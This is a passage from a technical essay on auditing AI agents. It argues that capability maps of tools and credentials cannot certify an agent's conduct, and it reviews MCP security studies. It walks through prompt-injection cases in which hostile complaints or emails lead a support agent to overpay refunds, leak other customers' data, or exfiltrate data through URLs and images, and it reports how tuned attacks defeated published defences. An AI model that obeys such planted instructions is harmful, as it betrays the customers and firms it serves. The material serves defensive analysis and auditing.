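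Edelman took about half a million of the most popular websites, as ranked by a large American internet provider. For their true behaviour he used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. It entered a fresh email address in each form it found and counted the messages that came back. It also installed the programs that sites offered on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. He then compared the results with the membership lists of TRUSTe and a stricter competitor, BBBOnLine:

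| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. About 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. The difference remained significant when Edelman controlled for traffic and type of domain. It also held when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

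Edelman explains the result by adverse selection. A dubious site has a lot to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments, so dubious sites could get one easily. The problem seems to have grown with time. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006, though Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour.

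BBBOnLine evaluated its applicants in more detail, and its figures look better, but the evidence that strictness helped is thin. With only 287 certified sites, the difference isn't statistically significant. In the regression limited to sites with forms or downloads, the estimate changes sign and is also not significant. Strictness had drawbacks too. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

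TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, that every successful site had to change something first, and that one of the four sites Edelman had singled out was on its customer list by mistake and had never held a seal. It also complained that SiteAdvisor tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy. Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

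More basically, SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe applied different requirements. According to Edelman's own comparison, TRUSTe's privacy seal did not restrict how much email a site sent or what software it offered. The privacy policy of one certified site, Maxmoolah, allowed it to pass on users' addresses, and a single address entered there attracted 485 emails a week. The site may have been doing exactly what its policy disclosed. The study therefore shows that visitors who took the seal to mean "this site is safe" were relying on something TRUSTe had not attested, but it can't show that TRUSTe's statements were false. The seal also covered only the website. In its reply, TRUSTe treats software as outside its website requirements and promises a separate programme for it.

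A different problem is surveillance, the checking of sites after they are certified. The US Federal Trade Commission (2015) later alleged that TRUSTe had failed to conduct promised annual recertifications more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and it approved a final order settling the case. TRUSTe put the missed reviews at less than 10% of the total, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. Even if that figure is right, a visitor in those years could not tell whether a given seal rested on a recent review.

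In both cases, the firm being assessed hired the certifier. PIP appointed TÜV Rheinland, and TRUSTe charged websites up to $7,999 a year and earned nothing from those it turned away. This arrangement is common and doesn't prove that either certifier was lenient. But a buyer of agents should find out who paid for a certificate as well as what it covers.

### Why a map does not certify an agent

The case against treating a capability map as a certificate has three premises:

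1. A certificate states that specified requirements have been shown to be met, on the authority of a third party.
2. A capability map states which actions are open to an agent.
3. Most requirements on agents concern conduct or control, and the set of open actions does not settle whether an agent meets them.

A map therefore does not certify an agent. The first two premises are close to definitions, so the argument depends on the third.

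A capability map settles a requirement only if any two agents with the same map would both meet it or both fail it. Suppose a support agent must refund no more than the customer paid, and two shops use it with the same six tools, credentials and limits. In the first shop, every refund in March matched the price of the order. In the second, a customer persuaded the agent to refund £200 for a £38 kettle. The first agent met the requirement and the second broke it, despite having the same map. Adding to the list of actions open to the agents would not distinguish them, because both could have made the excessive refund.

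The same test gives different results for different requirements:

| Requirement on the support agent | What it concerns | Can agents with the same accurate map differ? |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot read stored card numbers | Access | No |
| It cannot refund more than £200 in one call | Access, if the payment service enforces the cap | No |
| It never refunds more than the customer paid | Conduct | Yes |
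| A supervisor considers every refund above £100 | Control | Yes |
| Every refund leaves a record that the seller cannot alter | Control | Yes |

The fourth row holds even though the map has a column for approval steps. If the firm added such a step, a good map would list it, but the entry would be the same whether the supervisor read each request or approved forty at once. It would also be the same if somebody had switched the step off for a busy week and then restored it. Zhao's auditor faced the same difficulty with the document agent's approval step.

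"Most" in the third premise is a judgement, since nobody seems to have counted. It fits Zhao's typical claims about email approval and logging, which concern control. The argument does not need the word, because a certificate covers all the requirements in its scheme, and a single requirement about conduct is enough to make the map insufficient for that certificate.

A supplier might try to close the gap by having a third party check the map. ISO includes data and claims among the possible objects of conformity assessment, so a certifier could attest that a map was accurate and complete on a given date. This would be useful, since official inventories often turn out to be incomplete, but it would certify the map, not the agent. If a seller advertised it as a certificate for the agent, buyers might make the same mistake that visitors made with the trust seals.

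### Requirements about access alone

A capability map can establish that an agent meets some of the requirements in the table, because those requirements concern only access. For example, the support agent must not be able to read stored card numbers. If somebody has checked the map against the database's own grants and confirmed that the agent's login cannot open the table of cards, the requirement is met regardless of how the model behaves or who tries to trick it. A thousand test conversations in which the agent never revealed a card number would be weaker evidence, because it might reveal one in the next conversation.

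The third premise is false for requirements that limit an agent's access, so the conclusion does not hold for them. A verified map can be the main evidence for these requirements, and an assessor who insisted on behavioural tests instead would be wasting the client's money. A firm can also turn a rule about conduct into a rule about access. Checking the rule "The agent does not issue large refunds" requires evidence about behaviour, but if the payment service rejects any refund above £200, the map and a check of the cap are nearly enough.

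The map still does not establish whether the agent complies with the rule on stored card numbers. Customers sometimes email a photograph of their bank card to prove a purchase, and `read_inbox` opens attachments. The map correctly lists "all messages and attachments" for that tool. Whether this access breaks the rule depends on the meaning of "stored card numbers", which could cover only the table in the database or any card number on the firm's systems, including one in a mailbox. Somebody has to settle what the requirement means, compare the evidence with it and reach a verdict. If the seller does all this, the result is a first-party statement.

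With a more mechanical rule, such as "no tool can delete a customer record", the decision might take a minute and is fairly called a formality. The independent party still adds something, because it puts its name to the verdict, has to check again later and can withdraw the certificate if the tools change. It also has to be satisfied that the map is right, since one error matters more in a map than in a sample. An auditor who overlooks one bad refund in a sample of 300 gets a slightly wrong estimate of how often the agent overpays, but if the map omits one login that opens the table of cards, the verdict on the card rule is wrong.

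## What a map can establish by itself

An auditor may want to conclude that an agent could do something, that it cannot, or that it will not, and each conclusion requires more from the map than the one before. A map that omits the agent's login to the card table is wrong about whether the agent can access stored card numbers, but it can still correctly show that the agent can refund £150.

### Could, cannot and will not

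One working entry in a capability map is enough to establish that an agent could refund £150. The map lists `issue_refund` with a cap of £200, the payment key is valid, and the harness runs the call if the model proposes it. If the key had expired, the map would still list the tool, but the payment service would reject every refund. One test refund shows whether the entry works. If it does, the agent could make the refund even if the map omits other tools.

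"The agent cannot do X" is much harder to show, because it is a claim about every route to X. For a route *r*, write N(*r*) for the permissions the route needs. Write T for the permissions the agent truly holds and M for those on the map. The auditor can see M but not T, so she has to argue as follows:

1. For every route *r* to X, N(*r*) includes a permission that is not in M.
2. The map is complete, so T contains nothing outside M.
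3. The systems along each route enforce their limits, so they refuse an action when the agent lacks a permission it needs.
4. Therefore the agent cannot do X.

A map can show that an agent cannot delete customer records only if it lists every tool the agent has. Suppose a support agent's map lists six tools, none of which deletes anything, and a read-only database login. While setting the agent up, an engineer also connected a seventh tool, `run_script`, to import old cases, gave it the administrator's login and forgot about it. All six rows of the map are correct, but the agent can delete the whole customer table.

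The auditor's confidence that an agent cannot do something can't exceed her confidence that the map is complete. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that the map omits a row that matters, rechecking the six listed rows won't lower that chance. Omissions are common, and they accounted for most of the differences between the generated AgentBound manifests and those written by hand.

The first premise can also fail. An agent can get an account deleted using only `send_email` if it asks the data team to delete it and they do. Routes through other people and programs are the hardest to list.

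It often helps to start from the thing at risk. For example, an auditor can use a database to list every login that is allowed to delete customer records. This list must still be complete, but it is usually much shorter than a list of everything the agent can do. The auditor then only has to establish that the agent holds none of those logins and can't get another program to use one.

A test run can prove that an agent is able to delete a record, but even a thousand runs without a deletion don't prove that it can't. *Ajar* (2026), a benchmark that measures how much privilege the defences around an agent leave open, notes that earlier security benchmarks compute every score from actual runs, so they don't penalise a defence for access it would have granted if the agent had acted differently. *Ajar* therefore presents most of its test cases directly to the defence, without running the agent,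 and records whether the defence would allow each action.

For the same reason, arguments from records need the records to be complete. In the teaching case from Zhao, the auditor finds an email for which the authorization server's log contains no approval. The missing approval contradicts the firm's claim that a person approved every such email, but only if the log is complete for the whole period in which someone could have approved it.

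A capability map can show that an agent will not do something only by showing that it cannot. If the payment service rejected any refund above the price of the order, for example, the agent could not overpay. When the map leaves an action possible, evidence that the agent will not take it has to come from the agent's behaviour, because agents with identical maps can behave differently, as the ones in the two shops did with refunds.

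### Two design rules that rest on absence

Two well-known rules for building agents use the "cannot" inference. Both are meant to ensure that if hostile text takes control of the model, the model lacks something the attack needs.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving an agent three things at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out. If an attacker plants an instruction in content that an agent with all three reads, the agent may fetch the private data and send it to the attacker. This theft can't happen if any one of the three is missing.

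External communication includes methods that are easy to overlook. An agent can send data out by putting stolen text into a web address that it requests, causing an image to load, or giving a person a link to click. One tool may also combine several of the ingredients. In an attack on GitHub's official MCP server, that server alone could read public reports that anyone could file, open private code, and publish changes that exposed it. Willison adds that MCP encourages users to mix tools from different sources, in which case no single supplier can see that the combination is dangerous.

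Unlike a filter for hostile instructions, which leaves the tools in place, a rule based on a missing tool doesn't depend on the model spotting the attack. Willison distrusts products advertised as catching 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep rewording until one gets through. Stronger evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, which he summarised later that year in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). Its 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adjusting each attack to the defence. Attack success against most of these defences had originally been reported as near zero. The researchers got past most of them more than 90% of the time, and a competition with 500 human participants defeated all 12.

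Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three in one session should not act without a person's approval or some other reliable check. In Meta's example, a spam message tells an email assistant to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant read messages only from trusted senders, B by running it without private data, or C by restricting its emails to trusted recipients or having a person check each draft. An agent may also change configuration during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then losing the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

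The Rule of Two's important addition to the trifecta is "changes state". The trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison's newsletter acknowledges. The hostile complaint that asks the support agent to refund £200 steals no data, so the trifecta doesn't cover it, but the Rule of Two does because a refund changes state.

Willison soon objected, in an addition to *New prompt injection papers*, that Meta's diagram of the Rule of Two also marked the combination of A and C as safe. An agent that reads public web pages and can send email from the firm's address may have no private data to leak, but an attacker could still make it send phishing messages in the firm's name. Meta does not claim that the rule is sufficient. It says the rule does not cover ordinary mistakes or excessive privileges, among other problems, and warns that a user may approve a dangerous action without reading the request.

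### Applying the rules to the support agent

On its current map, the support agent has all three of Meta's properties several times over:

| Tool | [A] Untrusted input | [B] Private data or sensitive system | [C] Changes state or communicates out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | Yes, anyone can write in | Yes | No |
| `search_cases` | Yes, old cases quote customers | Yes | No |
| `query_customers` | Possibly, customers type their own details | Yes | No |
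| `fetch_url` | Yes | No | Yes, through the address it requests |
| `send_email` | No | No | Yes |
| `issue_refund` | No | Yes, the payment service | Yes |

`read_inbox` and `send_email` alone would be enough for the trifecta. The firm can't remove untrusted input, because the agent's job is to handle emails from strangers, and the agent can hardly answer questions about orders without customer data. The remaining option is to restrict outgoing communication, for example by removing `fetch_url` and limiting `send_email` to the customer named in the case.

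Restricting replies to the customer named in the support case stops the simplest theft. If a stranger writes "send me the last ten customers' addresses at this account", the mail service rejects the recipient. But an attacker can become a customer by buying a cheap phone case. He then files a complaint that includes an instruction to look up another customer by her email address and quote her recent orders in the reply. `query_customers` accepts any customer's address, and the reply goes to the attacker because he is the customer named in the support case. Every call is within its limit. Meta's version of this restriction refers to trusted recipients, and a customer who has just written in is not one.

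The firm therefore has to restrict what the agent reads as well as where it writes. For the two changes to prevent data theft, all of the following must hold:

- The mail service takes the recipient from the case record, and neither the model nor the text of a message can change that record.
- While the agent works on a case, `query_customers`, `search_cases` and `read_inbox` return only material that belongs to the named customer.
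- Outgoing emails contain no links or images that the model has composed. Otherwise an email to an innocent customer could carry her data to an attacker's website when she clicks, or when her email program loads the picture.
- Each case starts a new session with no memory of earlier ones, so an instruction in one complaint can't wait for the next customer's data.
- No other listed tool sends free text out. A refund might, if the payment service passes a note on to the recipient.
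- The map is complete, and the systems enforce the limits in it.

The original map includes none of the case-by-case limits in the second item. It lists "all messages and attachments" as the data `read_inbox` can reach. A reviewer who knew only that the firm had removed one tool and restricted another could easily have declared the trifecta broken.

Even with all these assumptions, the agent fails the Rule of Two, because `issue_refund` still changes state in response to text from strangers. Meta's rule would require a person to approve each refund and, on a strict reading, each email. Approving every email would take a lot of staff time at a busy support desk, and the firm might reasonably decide that a reply containing only the customer's own data doesn't need approval. The firm would then be relying on the six assumptions above rather than on the rule.

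Meta also shows a less drastic option than removing `fetch_url`. Its example travel assistant may open web addresses from trusted sources, but not addresses it constructed. If the support agent needs to check parcels, the firm could let it open the courier's tracking pages using a number from the order record. The map entry would then need to specify who builds the address as well as which site it leads to.

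### Decisions a map supports

An imperfect map can support most governance decisions, because they depend on what the agent could do and don't require proof of what it cannot do. For example, if the firm finds a tool that nobody needs and removes it, the agent has less access, even if the map omits another tool.

Removing unneeded access is the clearest use of a map by itself. In *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, Sidik and Rokach (2026) studied OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents that offers every tool to every session by default. They measured the share of available tools that an agent uses. Summarising a document used 1 of 15, and the unused tools included one for running system commands. Their system, AgentWarden, cut the list for summarising tasks to four.

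AgentWarden does reduce access, but how much this limits attacks depends on which tools remain. Sidik and Rokach also ran it on AgentDojo, an existing benchmark with 949 prompt-injection cases in settings such as banking and office work. The attack success rate fell only from 90.3% to 88.9%. The researchers explain that these attacks arrive in the text that tools return, whereas AgentWarden controls tool calls. But a successful attack still ends in a call, so the attacks presumably used tools that AgentWarden allowed. Similarly, removing `fetch_url` from the support agent would not prevent a fraudulent refund. The other results are best treated as rough because they come from small tests by the system's developers, and the paper gives the improvement in the tool ratio on real sessions as 337% in one place and 952% in another.

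A map also helps a firm decide where to put approvals and tests. The support agent's map shows that nobody can recall a sent email and that the firm gets a refund back only if the customer repays it. Requiring a person's approval for emails and refunds is therefore worth the delay. Testers should also focus on these two actions rather than on actions such as deleting records, which a verified read-only login rules out.

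The owner column makes someone answerable for each tool. It shows, for example, that Finance has to explain why the agent has a payment key and decide whether the agent should keep it. OpenAI tells security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts, but a map can't show that for a particular refund.

During an incident, the credential column shows which credential to revoke and which other tools will stop working. If the support agent starts sending strange emails, revoking the mailbox login stops `send_email`, but `read_inbox` uses the same login, so the agent also stops reading complaints. Revoking the payment key stops only refunds. `fetch_url` has no credential to revoke, so the firm has to remove the tool or block it on the network. A gap in the map is more serious during an incident, because if the map omits `run_script`, which has the administrator's login, the firm can revoke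 every listed credential and still leave the attacker with the most powerful one.

Omissions also distort comparisons between products. If two support agents do the same work, a buyer has good reason to prefer one that looks up single orders over one that needs a login to the whole database. But a seller who leaves out rows appears to offer the safer product. Even when nothing is omitted, the number of rows is a poor guide to safety, because one tool that runs system commands can do more than six narrow ones. Before comparing two maps, a buyer should check that both sellers filled in the same fields and used "None" to mean the same thing.

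### Finding excess access from configuration alone

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with the same first author as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, tested how well software can identify the access an agent doesn't need by reading its configuration, without seeing the agent run. The benchmark contains 1,187 configurations from six sources. Each configuration lists an agent's capabilities, and each capability is labeled as either needed for the agent's task or excess.

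The main score is F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged capabilities that really are excess. Recall is the share of excess capabilities that the method flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. A method can't score well by flagging only one obvious case. However, 43% of the capabilities across all the sources are excess, so a method that flags every capability has a precision of 0.430, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.601. A useful method has to beat this score.

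The best-performing rule-based scanner combines five rules that match words in the agent's task with its declared capabilities. It scored 0.654, with a precision of 0.511 and a recall of 0.910. It found nine in ten of the excess capabilities, but almost half of its flags were false alarms. An AI model acting as a judge did somewhat better, at 0.695. The results vary widely by source:

| Source | How the excess labels arose | Flag everything | Combined rules | AI judge |
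|---|---|---|---|---|
| crewai | Two AI models agreed | 0.388 | 0.448 | 0.518 |
| n8n | Two AI models agreed | 0.154 | 0.411 | 0.362 |
| mcp | Two AI models agreed | 0.654 | 0.644 | 0.744 |
| injecagent | Tool lists from an attack benchmark | 0.750 | 0.961 | 0.990 |
| sweagent | Tools unused in one recorded run | 0.574 | 0.570 | 0.467 |
| synthetic | Researchers added excess tools | 0.763 | 0.842 | 0.972 |
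| All sources | Mixed | 0.601 | 0.654 | 0.695 |

The pooled score of 0.654 is close to the combined rules' score on only one of the six sources, mcp. Their scores range from 0.411 to 0.961, and on two sources they do slightly worse than flagging everything. Ranking the sources by score is also misleading, because the rules improve most over flagging everything on the source where they score lowest. That source is n8n, a collection of workflow templates, where they score 0.411 and flagging everything scores 0.154 because only about 8% of the capabilities are excess.

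The pooled figure also counts capabilities rather than configurations, so large MCP servers get most of the weight. One of these servers has 622 capabilities, 337 of them labelled as excess, while the 340 configurations from injecagent contain 510 excess capabilities in total. A method's result on a single server can therefore noticeably change the overall score.

Tool order explains the high scores on injecagent more simply than good detection does. Every configuration lists the tool the user needs first and the attacker's tools after it. Zhao and colleagues found that a rule that keeps the first capability and flags all the others, without reading any names, scores a perfect 1.000, so a method can do well on this source without recognising excess access. Scores on the synthetic source also mostly reflect how the researchers built it.

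The labels on the other sources are uncertain too. For sweagent, the researchers acknowledge that a tool an agent didn't use in one recorded run may still be necessary for the next task. AgentWarden's ratio has the same limitation, since a support agent that issues no refunds on Monday may need `issue_refund` on Tuesday. On crewai, n8n and mcp, "excess" means that two AI models agreed a capability was unnecessary. The improvement over flagging everything passes the researchers' checks only on crewai and n8n, the two sources where the labelling models agreed with each other least. The researchers suggest that human auditors relabel a sample to find out how much of the improvement is real.

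*SkillScope* (2026) looks for excess privileges in agent skills, which are packages that agents can load to perform particular tasks. It validates its findings by replaying tasks in an isolated environment. Replaying can confirm that a suspicious action happens, which inspecting the configuration can't do, but it covers only the tasks replayed.

A firm reviewing its own agents can use a scanner of this kind to find questions to ask. If it flags `fetch_url`, the support manager can explain what the tool is for or agree to remove it, and a false alarm takes a few minutes to resolve. A seller who claims that such a scanner has shown that an agent has no excess access is making a much stronger claim. Zhao asks sellers who make claims about detecting excess access to name the exact tool version and what it evaluated, compare the result on each data source with a trivial method, and let someone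 else rerun it. Even then, a good result on published configurations doesn't establish that the scanner will work on the buyer's own deployment.

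## Whether the map matches the system

A scanner that looks for excess access takes the entries in a capability map as given, and so does a buyer who compares two maps. The entries can be wrong in three ways, and the support agent's map could easily contain all of them:

- An omitted entry: the map has no row for `run_script`, the forgotten import tool.
- A false entry: the map gives `issue_refund` a limit of £200, but the limit exists only as a sentence in the tool's description, and the code passes any amount to the payment service.
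- An entry that was once true: the map lists `search_cases` as read-only, which was correct until the supplier added case editing.

An auditor can find the false limit by reading the code or by trying a refund of £201. The map doesn't list `run_script`, so she has to find it from another source. Correcting the outdated row won't help for long if the supplier can change the tool again without telling anyone.

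### Descriptions compared with code

People who map MCP tools often start with the suppliers' descriptions. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such descriptions disagree with the code, using 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers.

They treat a tool as a pair. D is everything the model can see, meaning the name, input format and description, and C is the code. Write F for the tool's function and E for its effects on its surroundings, such as the files it changes or the data it sends out. A tool is inconsistent if

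F(D) ≠ F(C), or E(C) ⊈ E(D).

The first condition applies to any difference between a tool's described function and its actual one, while the second applies only to effects that the description omits. If a description says the tool writes a file and it never does, the second condition doesn't apply. This is reasonable, since a needless warning does less harm than a hidden effect.

Shi and colleagues divide inconsistencies into seven kinds, four of function and three of effect. If the description of `search_cases` were "searches past cases by keyword", they might look like this:

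| Kind | Example for `search_cases` |
|---|---|
| Undeclared function | The code also searches staff email |
| Overclaimed function | The description adds "and open cases", but the code searches only closed ones |
| Misclaimed function | The code deletes the matching cases |
| Ambiguous function | The description is just "handles cases" |
| Undeclared resource use | The code copies the whole archive before each search |
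| Undeclared change of state | The code reopens every case it finds |
| Undeclared data leak | The code sends each search to an outside company |

Their program, DCIChecker, compares a tool's description with its code without running the tool. It finds where Python code registers a tool, extracts the description, and follows calls from the tool's main function through up to three levels of helper functions. It also picks out sensitive operations, such as network requests. An AI model then receives the description and the code twice, once to check that they agree and once to find a disagreement. If the two answers differ, even just on the kind of fault, the program has the model weigh both arguments and decide.

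Asking twice matters because the wording changes the answer. On 400 real tools that the researchers labelled by hand, the first question alone caught 47% of the inconsistencies. The second caught all of them, but 21% of its flags were false alarms. The combined method caught 97.46%, and 96% of its flags were correct.

DCIChecker probably caught less than 97.46% of the inconsistent tools in the full set. The researchers calculated that figure from a sample of 400 tools, 200 that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed, although it flagged only about one in nine overall. Five of the 200 passed tools turned out to be inconsistent. If the same 2.5% of the roughly 15,100 tools it passed in total were inconsistent, it missed nearly 380 and caught about 83% of the inconsistent tools. Five cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the true rate of inconsistency is probably somewhat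 higher than the published one.

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the 19,200 tools, or 9.93%. Excluding the 2,170 tools that had no description to check, the rate was 11.20%. The most common fault, in 35.4% of the flagged tools, was a description of something the code couldn't do.

For a capability map, the most worrying flagged tools are the 24.8% whose main fault was an undeclared side effect, about 470 tools or 2.8% of those checked. One of them converts PDF files to text. The files are local according to its description, but the code uploads them to an outside service, so a map based on the description would list "None" under destinations.

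Descriptions that overclaim can be dangerous too. One tool places orders on an exchange. Its description includes a step in which the user must approve the order, but the code places the order without that approval. An auditor who copied the description into the approval column would record a safeguard that doesn't exist.

The study covers only Python servers from public marketplaces. A supplier that reviews its descriptions at every release may do much better.

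### The chance of a mismatch among six tools

Suppose each of the support agent's six tools had a 9.93% chance of a mismatch, independent of the others. The chance of at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0993)⁶ ≈ 0.47.

At the 11.20% rate for tools that have descriptions, the chance would be 51%. Either way, a buyer who accepted the supplier's descriptions would have about an even chance of being wrong about at least one of the six.

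But the faults cluster by server, as Shi and colleagues found. Only 183 servers (8.27%) had three or more inconsistent tools, and these held 60.30% of all the cases. Inconsistent tools turned up in 35% of servers. If every server had the average 8.7 tools and faults were independent, the share would be about 60%. Some of the gap arises because servers vary in size, but clustering probably explains much of the rest.

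Clustering makes a set of tools from one supplier less likely to contain any fault, but raises the expected number of faults if it contains one. If the six tools were always right or wrong together, the chance of a mismatch would be about 10%. The true figure for the support agent is probably between 10% and 47%, depending on how many suppliers wrote its tools and how careful they were, so 47% is not a suitable estimate for an audit report.

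Finding one fault can still help an auditor find others, because faults cluster within servers. In servers with several inconsistent tools, 66% of those tools shared their server's most common kind of fault. An auditor who finds a hidden side effect in `read_inbox` should look for a similar one in `send_email` if both tools have the same supplier.

MCP also lets suppliers attach machine-readable hints that indicate whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy data, whether repeating a call is harmless and whether it deals with outside systems. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) recorded these hints for 98,291 tools on remote servers in the official registry. It found no hints on 26.0% of the tools, and the same combination, which includes "read-only" and "non-destructive", on another 39.9%. The researchers didn't call any of the tools, so these figures describe only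 what suppliers declare. An auditor still has to look at the code to check whether the read-only hint on `search_cases` is correct.

### Reading the code and running it

Static analysis examines a program without running it, as DCIChecker does. Dynamic analysis runs the program and records its behaviour. The two can give very different results, as they did for nine deliberately vulnerable MCP servers in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026).

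The static analyser searches code for risky patterns, such as a command that starts another program, and adds up a risk score. The dynamic analyser runs the server in a container, sends it hostile inputs and records the files, connections and commands it uses. One server, which executes code that a caller sends, scored 0.0 in the static test and 65.3 in the dynamic one.

The static analyser can't read JavaScript, so all seven JavaScript servers scored 0.0, while the two Python servers scored 15.0 and 29.0. The comparison therefore isn't evidence that running a tool always reveals more than reading its code. A score of 0.0 is also misleading here, because it looks like a clean result when the analyser had examined nothing. An auditor given such a score should ask which files and languages the analyser covered.

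Five of the JavaScript servers received the same dynamic score, 60.7, although their flaws ranged from hidden instructions to outdated packages. The score may mostly reflect something else they had in common. The test didn't include a harmless server, so it's unclear what a safe one would have scored.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested servers that other people were running on the internet. Four searches in July 2026, each drawing on up to eleven sources, found 640 servers that responded as MCP servers should. Padilla tested 414 of them live and reported 68 vulnerabilities after checking them by hand.

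One of these bears directly on the support agent. A document server's `fetch_url` tool accepted any address, so Padilla gave it the address of an internal service that provides credentials to programs in Amazon's cloud. Because the call took 11.9 seconds, compared with a baseline of 0.3, Padilla inferred that the tool could reach the service. The evidence is indirect because Padilla deliberately didn't retrieve any credentials.

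The support agent's map lists "the public web" as the data its `fetch_url` tool can reach. If the tool runs inside the firm's network, it may also reach internal pages that nobody outside can open, which would make the entry false. The tool's description and code could be identical whether it is installed inside or outside the network, which is why Padilla tested live servers instead of relying on their registry entries.

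Padilla worked alone, covered only servers reachable over the web, and has not yet measured the error rates of the automated tests. The 68 vulnerabilities confirmed by hand are stronger evidence than the counts from those tests.

An accurate description can also leave out how far a tool reaches. "Adds files to a repository" accurately describes a tool that will also add a file from elsewhere on the machine. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for tools that an attacker could steer to files outside their proper scope. Of the 4,806 servers they sorted by purpose, 787 (16.4%) could handle files although file handling was not among their purposes. This is only a reason to investigate further, since a server may need to handle files to serve another purpose, such as storing notes.

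To confirm a case, the researchers inferred which folders a tool needed and planted a fake credential outside them. They then made three runs:

1. They sent a hostile request with no restrictions on the tool, and the fake credential had to come back.
2. They confined the tool to the inferred folders and sent an ordinary request, which had to work.
3. They repeated the hostile request with the tool confined, and the credential had to stay out of the response.

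In 136 of the 150 confirmed cases, the evidence was the exact text of the planted credential. One case was in Anthropic's server for Git, a system for managing code. A caller could add a file from outside the repository, then read its contents by requesting the pending changes. The server no longer has this flaw.

The second run is a useful control, because a tool that can't do anything would also pass the third. But the three runs can't show that the inferred folders were correct. The researchers did not measure how accurately they had inferred them, and a boundary that was too narrow would make legitimate access look like a fault. They also tested only selected candidates, so the 150 cases don't give a rate for MCP servers in general.

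The same flaw could make an entry in the support agent's map false. The map lists "None" for the data that `send_email` can reach. If the tool also accepts the path of a file to attach, an attacker's complaint might get the agent to attach the file containing the payment key.

Running an agent to observe it can cause real harm, because the environment may differ from the one declared. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed real-world breaches during misconfigured evaluations. Before an auditor tests `issue_refund` in what the seller describes as a test account, she should confirm with the payment service that no money can move.

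### Change after approval

Even an accurate map can soon go out of date. Many MCP tools run on the supplier's machines, where the supplier can change the code without changing the tool's name. According to *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for protecting tool definitions, the harness typically doesn't fetch and check a tool's full definition again once a user has approved it, so the user sees no new approval prompt. Security researchers call a malicious change like this a "rug pull". *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, includes a version in which a supplier passes a security review with harmless tool descriptions and then replaces them.

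In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) measured how often published entries in the official MCP registry change. Of 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network addresses. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, in that the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed.

These percentages make the problem sound worse than it is, because Kraishan counts every rewritten description as a silent change, however trivial, and 36.4% of the servers had one. More seriously, 370 servers (4.2%) moved their remote address to a different host but kept their registry name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client can tell a routine move from a takeover. If the supplier of `search_cases` made such a move, customers' cases would start going to a machine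 that nobody at the firm had approved.

The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so an auditor can't use it to find out that `search_cases` has gained a write action. Silent changes might still serve as a low-effort warning sign, since servers that had them had about three times the odds of a serious finding in Kraishan's source code scan. This is only a correlation, and a manual check confirmed just 56% of the scan's findings.

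How quickly entries change affects how often someone should check them. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 88.6 days. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed. Compounding this rate gives a predicted 35.8% of entries changed within 30 days, but the measured share was 11.9%. The prediction fails for much the same reason as the sum for six tools. It assumes that each change happens to a different server, but the most active 5% of servers produced 61% of the changes, and three-quarters of servers never changed.

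An auditor who rechecked the 5% of entries that had changed most often would catch only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed, because most of those servers had no earlier changes. Bharti recommends using a hash, a short code that is computed from a text and changes when the text does. The auditor rechecks an entry whenever its hash changes, and sweeps the whole list from time to time. Bharti's data cover only the registry's own entries, whose descriptions have at most 100 characters, so they can't show how often the tools themselves change.

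Firms can prevent some changes by pinning, which means fixing the exact version of each component that a system installs. *Scanning the Harness* (2026) found at least one unpinned MCP package in 260 (24.5%) of 1,063 coding-agent set-ups that used MCP. Two installations from the same unpinned configuration can end up with different versions, and a reviewer may have seen only one of them. Even when a package is pinned, the packages it depends on can still change unless a lockfile fixes their versions too.

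Even a pinned tool can start to behave differently. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools' responses changed although their pinned versions stayed the same. One possible reason is that a package on the user's machine can pass requests to a service that the supplier updates separately. A hash of the tool's definition can't detect a change that affects only behaviour.

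Chen and colleagues propose recording a tool's responses to a set of test requests at approval and comparing later responses with them. The method worked well for changes that those requests could reveal. In one experiment, however, two altered tools gave the usual answer to every test request and so always passed. A tool that began to copy customers' data to another company would also pass if its responses stayed the same.

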